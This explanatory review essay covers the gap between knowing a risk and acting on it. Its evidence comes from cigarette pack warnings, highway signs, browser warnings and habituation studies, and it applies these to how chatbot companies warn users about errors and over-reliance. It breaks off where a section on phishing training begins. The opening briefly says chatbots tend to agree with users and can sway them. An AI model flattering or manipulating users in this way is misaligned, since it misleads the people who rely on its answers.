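# The knowledge-behavior gap in risk communication with chatbot users

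## The gap between knowing a risk and acting on it

Risk communication means telling people about a possible harm so that they can avoid it. Health agencies have done this for decades with labels and campaigns, and software makers with on-screen warnings. Companies that run chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions in ordinary language, now have to do it too. Chatbots sometimes state falsehoods in fluent prose. They tend to agree with the user, they can change people's minds, and some people use them too much. Companies can easily tell users about these risks, but users may not change their behavior as a result.

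The knowledge-behavior gap is the difference between how much a message changes what people know or believe about a risk and how much it changes what they do. For example, many smokers can name the diseases that smoking causes but keep smoking. Similarly, a chatbot user may tell an interviewer that chatbots make mistakes, and believe it, then paste an answer into a report without checking it.

### From the message to the safer act

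The social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into twelve steps, from exposure to the message to making the new position a habit. According to The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, a person must pass through every earlier step to reach the next. Researchers who study warnings use a shorter version, the communication-human information processing (C-HIP) model. In the form Mayhorn and Wogalter (2010) describe in *Preface to the Special Issue*, a person's attention switches to the warning and stays there, and the person then goes through comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation before any change in behavior.

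For chatbot users, six steps are enough. They have to notice the message, understand it, believe it applies to them, intend to act, and act, and the act has to succeed. C-HIP ends at behavior, but people can check a chatbot's answer incorrectly. For example, they may search with the chatbot's mistaken terms and land on a page that repeats the mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when most people pass every step. Suppose 1,000 parents ask a chatbot how much of a medicine a child may take, and it gives all of them the same wrong dose. A line below the answer asks them to compare any dose with the leaflet in the box.

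| Step | Share who pass (invented) | Parents left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the line | 80% | 800 |
| Understand it | 90% | 720 |
| Believe it applies to this answer | 70% | 504 |
| Intend to check | 75% | 378 |
| Check | 60% | 227 |
| Find the error | 70% | 159 |

The line protects only about 16 percent of the parents, even though no step loses more than four in ten. A survey that measured only understanding would have produced a figure of 72 percent. The true gain is smaller than 16 percent, because some parents would have opened the leaflet anyway. If one in ten would have caught the error without any message, and these parents are spread evenly through the group, about 143 more parents catch it because of the line.

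The arithmetic also helps in choosing which step to improve. Printing the line so large that everyone notices it would raise the final number from 159 to 198. Putting the leaflet's dose table next to the answer, so that 90 percent of those who mean to check do so, would instead raise it to 238. In practice, a change at one step can affect another. An alarming message, for example, may attract more attention but convince fewer people.

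People also do not always take the steps in order. *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (Cranor, 2008) builds on C-HIP to explain why computer users fail at security tasks. Cranor offers the framework as a checklist and cautions that people may omit or repeat steps. She adds two steps that matter whenever the message and the danger come at different times: knowledge retention, which is remembering the message later, and knowledge transfer, which is recognizing a new situation as one the message covers. A warning that appears only when software has detected a hazard may spare the user that recognition. A general notice, meaning a standing statement that a chatbot can err, with no indication of where or when, leaves the recognition entirely to the user, whose attention to the notice also fades with repetition.

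### What a person must believe besides the facts

Two theories from health psychology describe what happens between understanding a message and intending to act on it. In the health belief model, people consider how susceptible they are to a harm and how serious it would be, and weigh the benefits of the recommended act against the barriers to it. In protection motivation theory, people appraise the threat and their ability to cope with it. The coping appraisal covers response efficacy (the belief that the safer act works), self-efficacy (the belief that one can carry it out) and the drawbacks of acting. The theories overlap considerably. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, treat perceived benefits in the first theory and response efficacy in the second as similar concepts under different labels.

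A user can know that chatbots make mistakes and still not act on it. Risk perception is a person's own judgment of how likely and how serious a harm is, and a user who accepts that chatbots make mistakes can still put their personal risk near zero, perhaps because their questions seem easy or because the last fifty answers looked fine. Another user may feel very much at risk but see no remedy, because they don't know where to check a legal citation or don't have time to do it. A message that only repeats that chatbots make mistakes doesn't address either user's problem.

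### How much behavior follows

Experimenters have repeatedly tested particular links in the chain, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, estimate the size of the effects. They usually report Cohen's d, which is the treated group's average minus the control group's average, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ). If unwarned users check 5 answers out of 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and warned users check 6, then d is 0.25. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rough convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With bell-shaped data, a d of 0.2 means the average treated person scores higher than about 58 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

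Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, examined how much people's behavior changes when their stated intentions change. A correlation between the two is weak evidence that intentions change behavior, since people who already exercise will also say that they intend to. Webb and Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 randomized experiments in which the treatment had produced a statistically significant increase in intentions, and looked at what participants did afterwards. A medium-to-large change in intentions (d = 0.66) led to a small-to-medium change in behavior (d = 0.36).

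Conner and Norman also report that in 15 other experiments from that meta-analysis, behavior rose by 0.20 even though intentions hardly changed (0.07). Evidently, some influences change behavior without changing stated intentions, perhaps by raising people's confidence that they can act. A trial that measures only intentions can therefore understate or overstate the effect on behavior, though overstating it seems more common. Later meta-analyses again found that behavior rose less than intentions, though the gap varied. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions rose by 0.45 and behavior by 0.15. In 25 experiments on exercise and diet, intentions rose by 0.64 and behavior by 0.41.

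According to Conner and Norman, people are more likely to act on stable intentions. In one study they cite, intention and behavior correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady over time and at 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. Competing goals also weaken the link. Conner and Norman describe a meta-analysis of interventions that had improved people's attitudes, in which the effect on behavior was smaller for things people must do often, such as eating well, than for rare ones, such as a cancer screening. It was also smaller for cutting a behavior down than for taking one up. These findings are discouraging for chatbots, because checking answers is a frequent chore that competes with finishing the task, and using a chatbot less means cutting a behavior down.

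Making people feel more at risk changes their intentions more than their behavior. Sheeran, Harris and Epton (2014), in *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, pooled experiments that had succeeded in raising the perceived likelihood or severity of a harm, the fear of it, or the regret people expected to feel. The average effect size was 0.31 for intentions across 217 tests and 0.23 for behavior across 93. The effects were larger, at 0.98 for intentions and 0.45 for behavior, when experiments also increased both people's belief that the safer act works and their confidence that they could manage it. This behavioral effect is roughly twice that of heightened risk in general, which is good support for protection motivation theory, but it is still less than half the effect on intentions.

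In one respect, these numbers overstate how well risk messages work. Sheeran, Harris and Epton included only experiments in which people's sense of risk had increased. In those experiments, the audience had already passed the noticing, understanding and believing steps of the chain, so the sample excludes notices that nobody reads.

*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) pooled meta-analyses from health, the environment, work and other fields, and compared intervention targets using odds ratios. The odds of an act are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the intervention made no difference. Interventions aimed at knowledge averaged 1.11, which the paper classes as negligible. Social support averaged 2.53 and habits 2.65,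 both classed as medium. Access, meaning practical resources that make an act easier, averaged 4.89. If 30 percent of people would do the safer thing unprompted, the average knowledge intervention would raise that to about 32 percent, one aimed at social support or habits to a little over half, and one aimed at access to 68 percent.

The individual effects behind the knowledge average are small. Education about climate change changed behavior only slightly (d = 0.09). Neither giving people information about vaccines (odds ratio 1.04) nor trying to correct misinformation (0.94) changed uptake much, whereas providing transport to a vaccination site, or a site nearby, doubled coverage. People who know more about money do manage it better, with a correlation of 0.29, but the correlation falls to 0.09 when researchers measure knowledge first and behavior later. Some of the larger correlation probably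 arises because people learn about a thing by doing it.

The averages in the accepted manuscript of *A Review of Determinants of Behavior and their Efficacy as Targets* (2024) are simple averages across meta-analyses, and they exclude interventions that combined several components. "Knowledge" in the ranking therefore means information more or less on its own. The review sorts interventions by intended target, without confirming that each one worked through that target. The review also warns that some behaviors and settings may be unlike the rest. Its sample covers behaviors such as recycling, condom use and exercise, and "access" includes measures as different as free transport and a pre-selected option on an organ-donation form. What would count as access for a chatbot user is a matter of interpretation, but a link that opens the source at the relevant passage seems a fair candidate.

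The odds ratio of 1.11 in this ranking converts to a d of only about 0.06, against 0.23 for heightened risk in the findings on risk appraisals. Much of the difference comes from how messages are classified. Albarracín and colleagues put messages about threat and personal susceptibility under emotions, where the average odds ratio is 1.60, or a d of about 0.26. Allowing for this, the two reviews agree quite well. Bare facts have very little effect, and facts that change a person's own sense of danger have somewhat more. Adding a workable response to the danger can bring the effect close to medium, at least in experiments that managed to instill all of those beliefs.

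Information usually has a small effect on behavior, so it is too strong to conclude that it has none. If ten million people use a service and 30 percent of them already take some precaution, even the knowledge figure would mean that one sentence on a screen leads roughly 220,000 more people to take it. An average near zero can also combine messages that worked well with others that did nothing or backfired, so individual trials are worth examining separately.

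### Skepticism, verification and reliance

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people who encounter hallucinations while using AI systems for a task. Hallucinations are plausible statements that are unfaithful to the facts or the source. The review separates skepticism, verification and reliance, which such studies often conflate. Skepticism is recognizing that an answer may be inaccurate or may need checking. Verification is checking the answer against another source, though a person may check and still miss the error. Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

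Doubting an answer, checking it and rejecting it can each occur without the others. A student may doubt an answer but still hand it in because the deadline is in ten minutes. Another may reject a correct answer on a hunch, without checking it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Blanchard and colleagues cite, an airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the same website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. Checking the website would have taken little effort, but the customer would have needed some reason to doubt the company's own chatbot.

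Blanchard and colleagues trace users' skepticism to two sources. Users may doubt an answer because it contradicts itself or something they know. They may also check an answer that looks good because they know that answers of that type, such as citations or figures, are wrong more often. The second source should matter a great deal, since a false answer can be as fluent as a true one, but none of the reviewed studies varied the type of content to test whether people become warier. In the reviewers' reading, general warnings have the weakest and most mixed record.

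They also found that researchers seldom measure skepticism or verification, the steps between a warning and a change in reliance. All 18 of the studies they classify look at reliance, but only six look at verification and two at skepticism. When a warning fails in a study that measures only reliance, nobody can tell whether users missed it, dismissed it, or checked and found no error. Each of those failures would need a different fix.

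Over-reliance is accepting a chatbot's answer or advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. To save time, people may rely on a system they distrust. Under-reliance is rejecting an answer or advice when it is right. Ibrahim and colleagues follow an older literature on automation in treating the two as opposite failures that can both leave people worse off.

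Discernment is the rate at which users accept right answers minus the rate at which they accept wrong ones. To see why this measure is useful, suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. When users reject its answer, they fall back on their own, which is right half the time.

| User (invented) | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Discernment | Ends up right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
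| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 50 |
| Selective, before a warning | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 82 |
| Selective, after a warning | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 76 |

A user who rejects everything a chatbot says never over-relies on it but fares worst, and can lose more than convenience. If a chatbot correctly tells a man with chest pain to call an ambulance, and he dismisses the advice because chatbots make mistakes, his caution has put him in danger. Rejecting every answer takes no more judgment than accepting every answer, and both score zero on discernment.

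The warning in the last row halved over-reliance, from 40 to 20 percent, but it made the user more suspicious of every answer, right or wrong. The user became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their final tally is worse than that of a user who accepts everything. In a trial that counted only accepted errors, the warning would look like a success.

Whether such a trade is bad depends on the stakes. When accepting one wrong answer could kill, as with a drug dose, it may be sensible to reject many good answers to stop a few bad ones, provided the user has a better source to turn to. Discernment weighs both kinds of mistake equally, regardless of how much harm each does. To measure it, researchers have to show people right answers as well as wrong ones. If they show only wrong answers, they can't distinguish a warning that improves judgment from one that just makes people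 less trusting of every answer.

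## Picture warnings on cigarette packs

The warning on a cigarette pack is probably the best-studied risk message. In the United States, a 1965 law first required one sentence in small print on the side of each pack: "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health." As *Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels in the United States* recounts, the Federal Trade Commission concluded in 1981 that the sentence was overexposed, outdated, abstract and not personally relevant. In 1984 Congress replaced it with four rotating messages, two of which named particular harms such as lung cancer, but these were still text on the side of the pack. Other countries required large pictures of the diseases that smoking causes. About 110 countries now require graphic warnings, according to Global Issues' *Tobacco control efforts protect three-quarters of the world's population, WHO report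 finds* (2025).

### How a picture could change smoking

A photograph of a gangrenous foot adds little to what most smokers have already heard, so researchers have looked for other ways it might work. *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior* (Brewer, Hall and colleagues, 2016) discusses several. The picture may provoke fear or disgust and keep the harm on the smoker's mind. It may start conversations in which friends and family repeat the message, or spoil some of the pleasure of smoking. It may also convince smokers that the danger is greater than they thought, as a theory based on information would predict.

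*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar, Hall and colleagues, 2015) pooled 37 experiments comparing picture warnings with text warnings, with 33,613 participants in total. Picture warnings did better on 20 of 25 psychological measures. But most of the experiments showed the warnings on a computer screen, and only one measured smoking itself. It found no change, which is weak evidence because it included only 56 smokers.

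### Two trials on real packs

Brewer and colleagues ran a much larger trial with 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina. Over four weeks, the smokers brought in about eight days' supply of cigarettes at a time so that staff could stick labels on the packs. Half the smokers, chosen at random, got a standard US text warning on the side of the pack, and the other half got a picture with a text warning that covered the top half of the front and back. A pack-a-day smoker might see such a label 600 times in a month.

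During the trial, 40 percent of the picture group and 34 percent of the text group stopped smoking for at least a day in an attempt to quit. At the end, 5.7 percent of the picture group and 3.8 percent of the text group had not smoked for at least seven days. This second result is less certain because the difference amounts to about 20 people. Its odds ratio is 1.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values compatible with the data) from 1.02, almost no effect, to 2.29.

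The pictures had their largest effects on feelings and attention. Fear averaged 2.4 on a five-point scale in the picture group and 1.8 in the text group. Smokers in the picture group also thought more about the warning and talked about it more often, 1.8 times in the past week compared with 1.2. But both groups rated their likelihood of being harmed by smoking at an average of 3.4 out of 5, almost the same as at the start, though the scale left plenty of room for an increase.

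Smokers in this trial changed their behavior a little with almost no change in their beliefs about the danger, the reverse of the usual knowledge-behavior gap. Converted to Cohen's d, the effect of the pictures was about 0.5 on fear, 0.15 on intentions to quit, 0.14 on quit attempts and 0.03 on the perceived likelihood of harm. The pictures seem to have worked as an unpleasant reminder, repeated many times a day. UNC's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior because they are upsetting*, a university summary of a later analysis, gives much the same explanation. That explanation is less certain than the effect itself, because smokers were randomly assigned to get pictures but not to be upset by them, and those already close to quitting may have reacted more strongly.

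The trial also can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of its size and position, since the text labels were smaller and on the side of the pack. Smokers reported their own quit attempts, and some may have guessed which answer the researchers hoped for. Even in the text group, more smokers reported a quit attempt during the trial (34 percent) than in the month before it (26 percent), perhaps because the weekly surveys made them think about their smoking.

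Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, tested a longer exposure on smokers who were less willing to quit. They recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit and who bought their cigarettes from a study website for three months. One group received its usual US packs. Another received olive-colored packs with Australian warning pictures, including gangrene and throat cancer. The third received olive packs with neither pictures nor branding, to test whether removing the branding was enough. Participants answered questions about their smoking by text message throughout.

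The pictures again changed how people felt. By the end, smokers with picture packs rated their cigarettes' taste, satisfaction and relief of craving almost half a standard deviation lower than smokers with the usual packs, and they had come to think about quitting more often. The blank packs had neither effect. But all three groups cut down by about two cigarettes a day, with no clear difference between them. Saliva tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, showed no difference either.

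| | Four-week trial | Three-month trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,149 smokers | 357 daily smokers not ready to quit |
| Comparison | Large pictures vs. text on the side | Picture packs vs. usual US packs (and blank packs) |
| Thoughts of quitting | Intention 2.7 vs. 2.5 on a four-point scale | Peak rise of 0.60 vs. 0.34 on a four-point scale |
| Early steps | Quit attempt: 40% vs. 34% | Four smoke-free hours in a week, at peak: 45% vs. 35%, not a significant difference |
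| Not smoking at the end | 5.7% vs. 3.8%, for 7 days | 5.5% vs. 4.7%, for 30 days |
| Biological check | None | Cotinine, in two-thirds of participants |

The two trials' findings can both be right, though they look contradictory. Most attempts to quit fail. In the four-week trial, 428 smokers in the picture group tried to quit, but only about 61 had gone at least a week without cigarettes when the trial ended. Strong and colleagues used a harder measure, 30 days without a cigarette, and chose participants because they weren't ready to quit. The volunteers in the four-week trial may have been keener to quit than smokers in general.

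The three-month trial was also too small to detect a modest effect on quitting. By a standard calculation, a trial needs nearly 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in quitting from 3.8 to 5.7 percent. The picture and usual-pack groups had fewer than 120 each, and only 16 people in the whole trial had quit for 30 days. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.32 to 3.79, so the results are compatible with a large benefit or none. Only about 60 percent of the smokers sent the olive packs got more than half of their cigarettes from them, which also diluted exposure. The result for consumption is more informative, because it makes a drop of more than about two cigarettes a day unlikely.

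The trials suggest that pictures slightly increase quit attempts, but do not establish whether they lead to lasting abstinence. Even a small effect may be worthwhile. Brewer and colleagues cite a US advertising campaign, *Tips from Former Smokers*, that raised quit attempts by only 3.7 percentage points, which amounted to an estimated 1.64 million attempts and 220,000 people quitting nationwide.

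### Warnings, taxes and smoking bans

A tax makes smoking more expensive even for people who never look at the warning. A 10 percent price rise cuts tobacco consumption by 4 to 5 percent, according to *Population-level interventions for the primary prevention of dementia*, which draws on the World Health Organization's 2021 manual on tobacco taxes. A computer model in *Comparison of smoking prevalence in Canada before and after nicotine vaping product access* assumes that a well-enforced smoking ban in indoor workplaces cuts the share of people who smoke by 6 percent, for example from 20 percent of adults to 18.8 percent. The modelers based this assumption on published reviews, Canadian studies and expert advice.

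If every extra person who stopped smoking for a week in the four-week trial never smoked again, the number of smokers would fall by 1.9 percent. Many of them would relapse, although a permanent warning might also prompt new attempts later. By this rough estimate, picture warnings are much less effective than a workplace ban. How they compare with taxes depends on age. In the Canadian model, a 10 percent price rise lowers smoking by 6 percent among people aged 15 to 20 but by only 1 percent among those aged 35 to 64. However, governments can keep raising a tax, while the space for pictures on a pack is limited. *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts* (Hefler, 2024) reports an estimate that changes in tax policy reduced global cigarette consumption by about 3 percent between 2014 and 2020, and that the best available tax policies would have reduced it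 by about 21 percent.

Comparisons of whole countries have not settled the ranking. In *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) compared countries on a large scale and concluded that smoking bans, health warnings, advertising bans and taxes all reduce smoking, and do more in combination. But studies of warnings alone have had conflicting results. Strong and colleagues cite a Canadian analysis that linked picture warnings to less smoking and a 60-country analysis that found no such link.

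It is difficult to separate the effects of these policies because governments often introduce them together. Suppose a country puts pictures on packs, raises its tobacco tax and bans smoking in bars in the same year, and smoking then falls by 5 percent. To estimate the pictures' effect, a researcher needs similar countries that changed only one of these policies, and there are few. Smoking may already have been falling, and governments may be more willing to act where the public has turned against smoking. If the policies also strengthen one another, as Flor and colleagues found, part of the fall comes from the combination rather than from any single policy.

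### When the risk is personal

A smoker may accept that cigarettes kill people and still not expect to die from smoking. One possible remedy is to replace the general warning with a personal result, such as a genetic test showing a raised risk of lung cancer. Hollands, French and colleagues (2016) reviewed 18 controlled trials of this idea in *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour*. In a typical trial, smokers at a British stop-smoking clinic all received a leaflet and a 20-minute session on quitting, and some also learned whether they carried a gene variant linked to lung cancer.

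The genetic results made little or no difference. Across six trials with 2,663 smokers, the odds ratio for quitting was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35). Physical activity didn't change, and diet improved slightly, if at all. Smokers who learned that they had the risky variant were not clearly more likely to quit than those who learned that they didn't (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.81 to 1.97). This comparison matters because some people get good news from the test and may relax, so the average could hide opposite reactions.

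Hollands and colleagues rated most of this evidence as low-quality. Only four of the 18 trials had a low risk of bias, and many were too small to detect a modest effect. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that risk information fails to change behavior because it isn't personal. A smoker gets a genetic result once, in a clinic or a letter, and can put it out of mind, but sees the picture on the pack with every cigarette. That difference may explain why an impersonal picture influenced some smokers when a personal result did not, though no trial has compared the two directly.

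### A vivid message at the wrong moment

Pictures may work by attracting attention, but a message can also attract too much of it. At least 28 US states have displayed the year's road deaths on electronic highway signs to encourage careful driving. *Roadside safety messages increase crashes by distracting drivers* (Hall and Madsen, 2022) reports a study of 880 such signs in Texas. From August 2012, the state showed the death count for only one week each month, before a meeting of its transportation commission. This let Hall and Madsen compare crashes on the same stretch of road between that week and the rest of the month, adjusting for hour, day, weather and holidays.

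Crashes in the ten kilometers after a sign were 2 to 3 percent more frequent in the weeks with death counts. The University of Toronto's *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* gives a larger figure, 4.5 percent, for the effect of a displayed message. The figures presumably differ because signs didn't show the count throughout each campaign week. Hall and Madsen checked whether these weeks were simply more dangerous by looking at roads leading up to the signs, where drivers hadn't yet seen them, and at corresponding weeks before the campaign began. They found no increase in either.

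Hall and Madsen think that the signs made drivers anxious and distracted them. The crash patterns fit this well. Crashes increased more when the number on the sign was higher, and most in January, when the signs showed the whole previous year's total. The increase was concentrated on complicated stretches of road. Collisions between vehicles became more common but single-vehicle crashes did not, as one would expect if drivers were drifting out of their lanes rather than leaving the road. The effect was still present after five years, so drivers had apparently not learned to ignore the signs.

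Studies in other states don't show the same harm. *Messaging and Driving* (Cardazzi, 2021) found no more crashes in Virginia when signs displayed safety messages than when they displayed ordinary ones such as travel times. Crashes did increase when a sign cycled through several pages of text, which Cardazzi offers as a different explanation for the danger. However, he studied safety slogans in general, such as reminders to buckle up, which are less disturbing than a death count. *Effectiveness of Crash Fact/Safety Message Signs on Dynamic Message Signs* (Savolainen, Gates and colleagues, 2021) found no overall relationship in Michigan between crashes and how often signs showed safety messages. Neither study had an on-and-off schedule for death counts like the one in Texas, so neither overturns that result, but they make it risky to assume that every safety sign does harm.

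The Michigan study also suggests that some sign messages may work better than others. Speeding-related crashes were less common past signs that often showed messages about speeding or tailgating. Drivers were also more likely to obey the speed limit when a sign told them to move over for a vehicle on the shoulder. A parked police car had a more consistent effect, improving drivers' speed and lane position whatever the sign said.

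### From cigarettes to chatbots

The pictures that led to more quit attempts were on the packs, in view whenever smokers took out a cigarette, and they worked without teaching smokers anything new. A chatbot company can similarly place a message next to each answer. But it would have to consider how much the message would distract users, because someone working through a long calculation or a legal document may have as little attention to spare as a driver on a busy road. The smoking results may also underestimate how much a message would change chatbot users' behavior, since checking a figure doesn't require overcoming an addiction.

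The comparison works best for overuse. A person who wants to spend less time with a chatbot knows when they are opening it again, just as a smoker knows when they are lighting a cigarette.

Upsetting warnings work much less well for chatbot errors than for cigarettes. Every cigarette is harmful, so a smoker is right to avoid them all. A chatbot user can't see which answers are wrong, so an upsetting message could make them reject good answers along with bad ones, without getting any better at telling them apart. The cigarette trials don't show how likely that is, because there were no harmless cigarettes for smokers to reject by mistake.

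## Browser warnings and phishing training

Browser security warnings are closer than cigarette warnings to the messages a chatbot company might show. They appear on a screen while the user is busy with something else, and there is usually no danger, since most web pages are harmless. Browser makers can also record what people do next, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say they would do.

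Many of these warnings concern phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted company, usually by email, to get people to type a password into a fake website or open a harmful file.

### Warnings that interrupt

Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, staged a phishing attack on 60 people in Pittsburgh who thought they were in a study of online shopping. Participants used their own credit cards to buy paper clips from Amazon and a cheap item from eBay. After each purchase, an experimenter sent them an email that seemed to come from the shop and threatened to cancel the order unless they followed a link. The link led to an imitation login page.

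Forty participants then got a warning that covered or dimmed the page and made them choose between leaving and going on. Ten others got a passive warning, a small box that offered no choice or advice. The remaining ten got no warning.

| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 9 |
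| None | 10 | 9 |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone typing when it appeared dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people missed it at least once.

The two interrupting warnings also had different results, perhaps because Internet Explorer showed a similar page for less serious problems. Half of its users said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox users. "Oh, I always ignore those," one of them said. However, participants used the browser they already had, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

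People didn't have to understand a warning to benefit from it. Two Internet Explorer users thought the website was broken. They closed the window without reading the warning, clicked the link in the email again, and repeated this four or five times before giving up, so neither gave away a password. About a third of the people who obeyed a warning still expected to lose their order, because they believed the email was real.

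### Millions of real warnings

People may take risks in a laboratory that they wouldn't take at home, because they trust the experimenter or want to finish the task. Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem in *Alice in Warningland* by collecting data from ordinary Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it. In May and June 2013 they recorded 25.4 million warnings and how often users clicked through (dismissed the warning and went on to the page).

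| Warning about | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificates | 33.0% | 70.2% |

When a browser opens a secure connection, it checks a digital certificate that shows who runs the website, and it displays a certificate warning if the check fails. Someone may be intercepting the connection, but the owner may also have set up the site badly or let the certificate expire. Browsers usually can't distinguish these cases. By contrast, nearly all the warnings about phishing and harmful software were correct.

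In five of the six cases, most users obeyed the warnings, even though security experts at the time widely believed that users ignore them. Users were also more likely to obey the warnings that were nearly always right, but the warnings differed in appearance as well as in accuracy.

The large gap between the two browsers' certificate warnings is harder to interpret. Firefox saved a user's choice to trust a website, while Chrome showed the warning again at every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one faulty site but visits another nine times. That person's click-through rate is 50 percent in Firefox (one of two warnings) and 90 percent in Chrome (nine of ten), though the behavior is identical. Chrome also blocked some important sites, such as PayPal, when the certificate check failed. Those cases didn't count as decisions, and their exclusion may account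 for up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

The design of a warning also affects whether users obey it. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings*, describe an experiment in which Chrome briefly showed a version of Firefox's certificate warning. Users obeyed 44 percent of these warnings, up from about 30 percent in the 2013 data. The researchers estimate that the warning's design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference in how often users of the two browsers obeyed warnings.

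Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more careful. Among Firefox users, 35 percent of those on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked through phishing warnings, compared with 9 percent of those on Windows. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users feel safer or resent being told what to do. Among Chrome users, however, those on Linux were less likely than those on Windows to click through warnings about harmful software.

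### Safer behavior without better understanding

In 2014 Felt and colleagues rewrote and redesigned Chrome's certificate warning. They replaced references to a "security certificate" and an untrusted "entity" with a statement that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. To steer people toward safety, they made the button for leaving the site bright blue and the link for continuing plain gray text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced".

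To separate the effect of the wording from that of the design, they showed some users of Chrome's test versions the new text in the old design. Users turned back from 30.9 percent of warnings with the old text and design, 32.1 percent with only the new text, and 58.3 percent with both the new text and the new design. Each figure comes from more than 4,000 warnings. The new text alone multiplied the odds of turning back by about 1.06, and adding the new design multiplied them again by about 3.

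Google then gave the new warning to all Chrome users. Users who shared data went from obeying 37 percent of warnings to obeying 62 percent, and they still obeyed 61 percent several months later.

The researchers also surveyed people about the warnings' text, collecting 7,537 answers. One question asked what might happen if a person ignored the warning while checking email. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, not that the computer might get harmful software. With the old text, 37.7 percent answered correctly, and with the new text, 49.2 percent did, which is about what they would have scored by guessing. With either text, only 18 percent correctly chose bank statements when asked which information was at risk on a bank's website. Most thought everything was at risk, including files on their own computer.

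The wording improved one kind of understanding by 11.5 points but barely changed behavior. The design then changed behavior a great deal while people remained confused about the threat, which is the knowledge-behavior gap in reverse. The survey and the field test involved different people, though, so they can't show whether the people who understood more were the ones who turned back.

It is also uncertain how much of the new caution was useful. Felt and colleagues could not tell real attacks from false alarms, and some of the people who turned back were avoiding harmless pages. A browser maker can accept this because leaving a web page is usually safe, but a chatbot company has no equally safe action to steer its users toward.

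### Habituation

Habituation is declining attention to a repeated signal. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured it with brain scans. Activity in the brain's visual centers dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. The drop was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which look different each time.

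In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed the process for longer, putting 15 people in a scanner on five consecutive days. They showed them 20 warnings in a fixed form, each four times a day, and another 20 that varied, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. Participants' eyes rested on an image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline, which was smaller for the varied warnings.

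A person lying in a scanner risks nothing by ignoring a warning, so the researchers also ran a field test. For three weeks, students downloaded and ranked three apps each weekday on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. Some lists included a risky one, such as recording from the microphone at any time or charging purchases to the student's credit card. The researchers told the students to refuse those apps and warned that they might lose course credit for reviewing too many of them. Everyone had passed a quiz on the risky permissions before starting.

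At the start, students in both groups refused 87 percent of the risky apps. Three weeks later, those who always saw the same warning refused 55 percent, and those whose warning kept changing refused 76 percent.

A lack of knowledge can't explain the decline, because the students knew which apps to refuse. When the study ended, they still rated their concern about risky permissions at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for harmless ones, but they had increasingly installed the risky apps.

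Some students may have concluded that the apps were harmless because nothing bad ever happened. That could explain part of the decline in both groups, but not why warnings that changed their appearance worked better. The test was fairly small, with 102 students left after 32 dropped out. The varied warnings also lost some of their effect, and how well they would work after a year is unknown.

Frequency probably matters more than appearance. The students saw almost five permission lists a day. Most Chrome users see at most one certificate warning a month, which may be why the redesigned warning was still working months later. Akhawe and Felt noticed a similar pattern among Chrome's certificate warnings: users clicked through the most common kind 82 percent of the time and the rarer warning about expired certificates 57 percent of the time. They also dismissed the common kind faster. A line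 of text under every chatbot answer would appear more often than any of these.

### Teaching people to spot phishing

Training is harder to make effective than a warning, because people must remember it when they encounter a threat. Many employers test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice on avoiding phishing.

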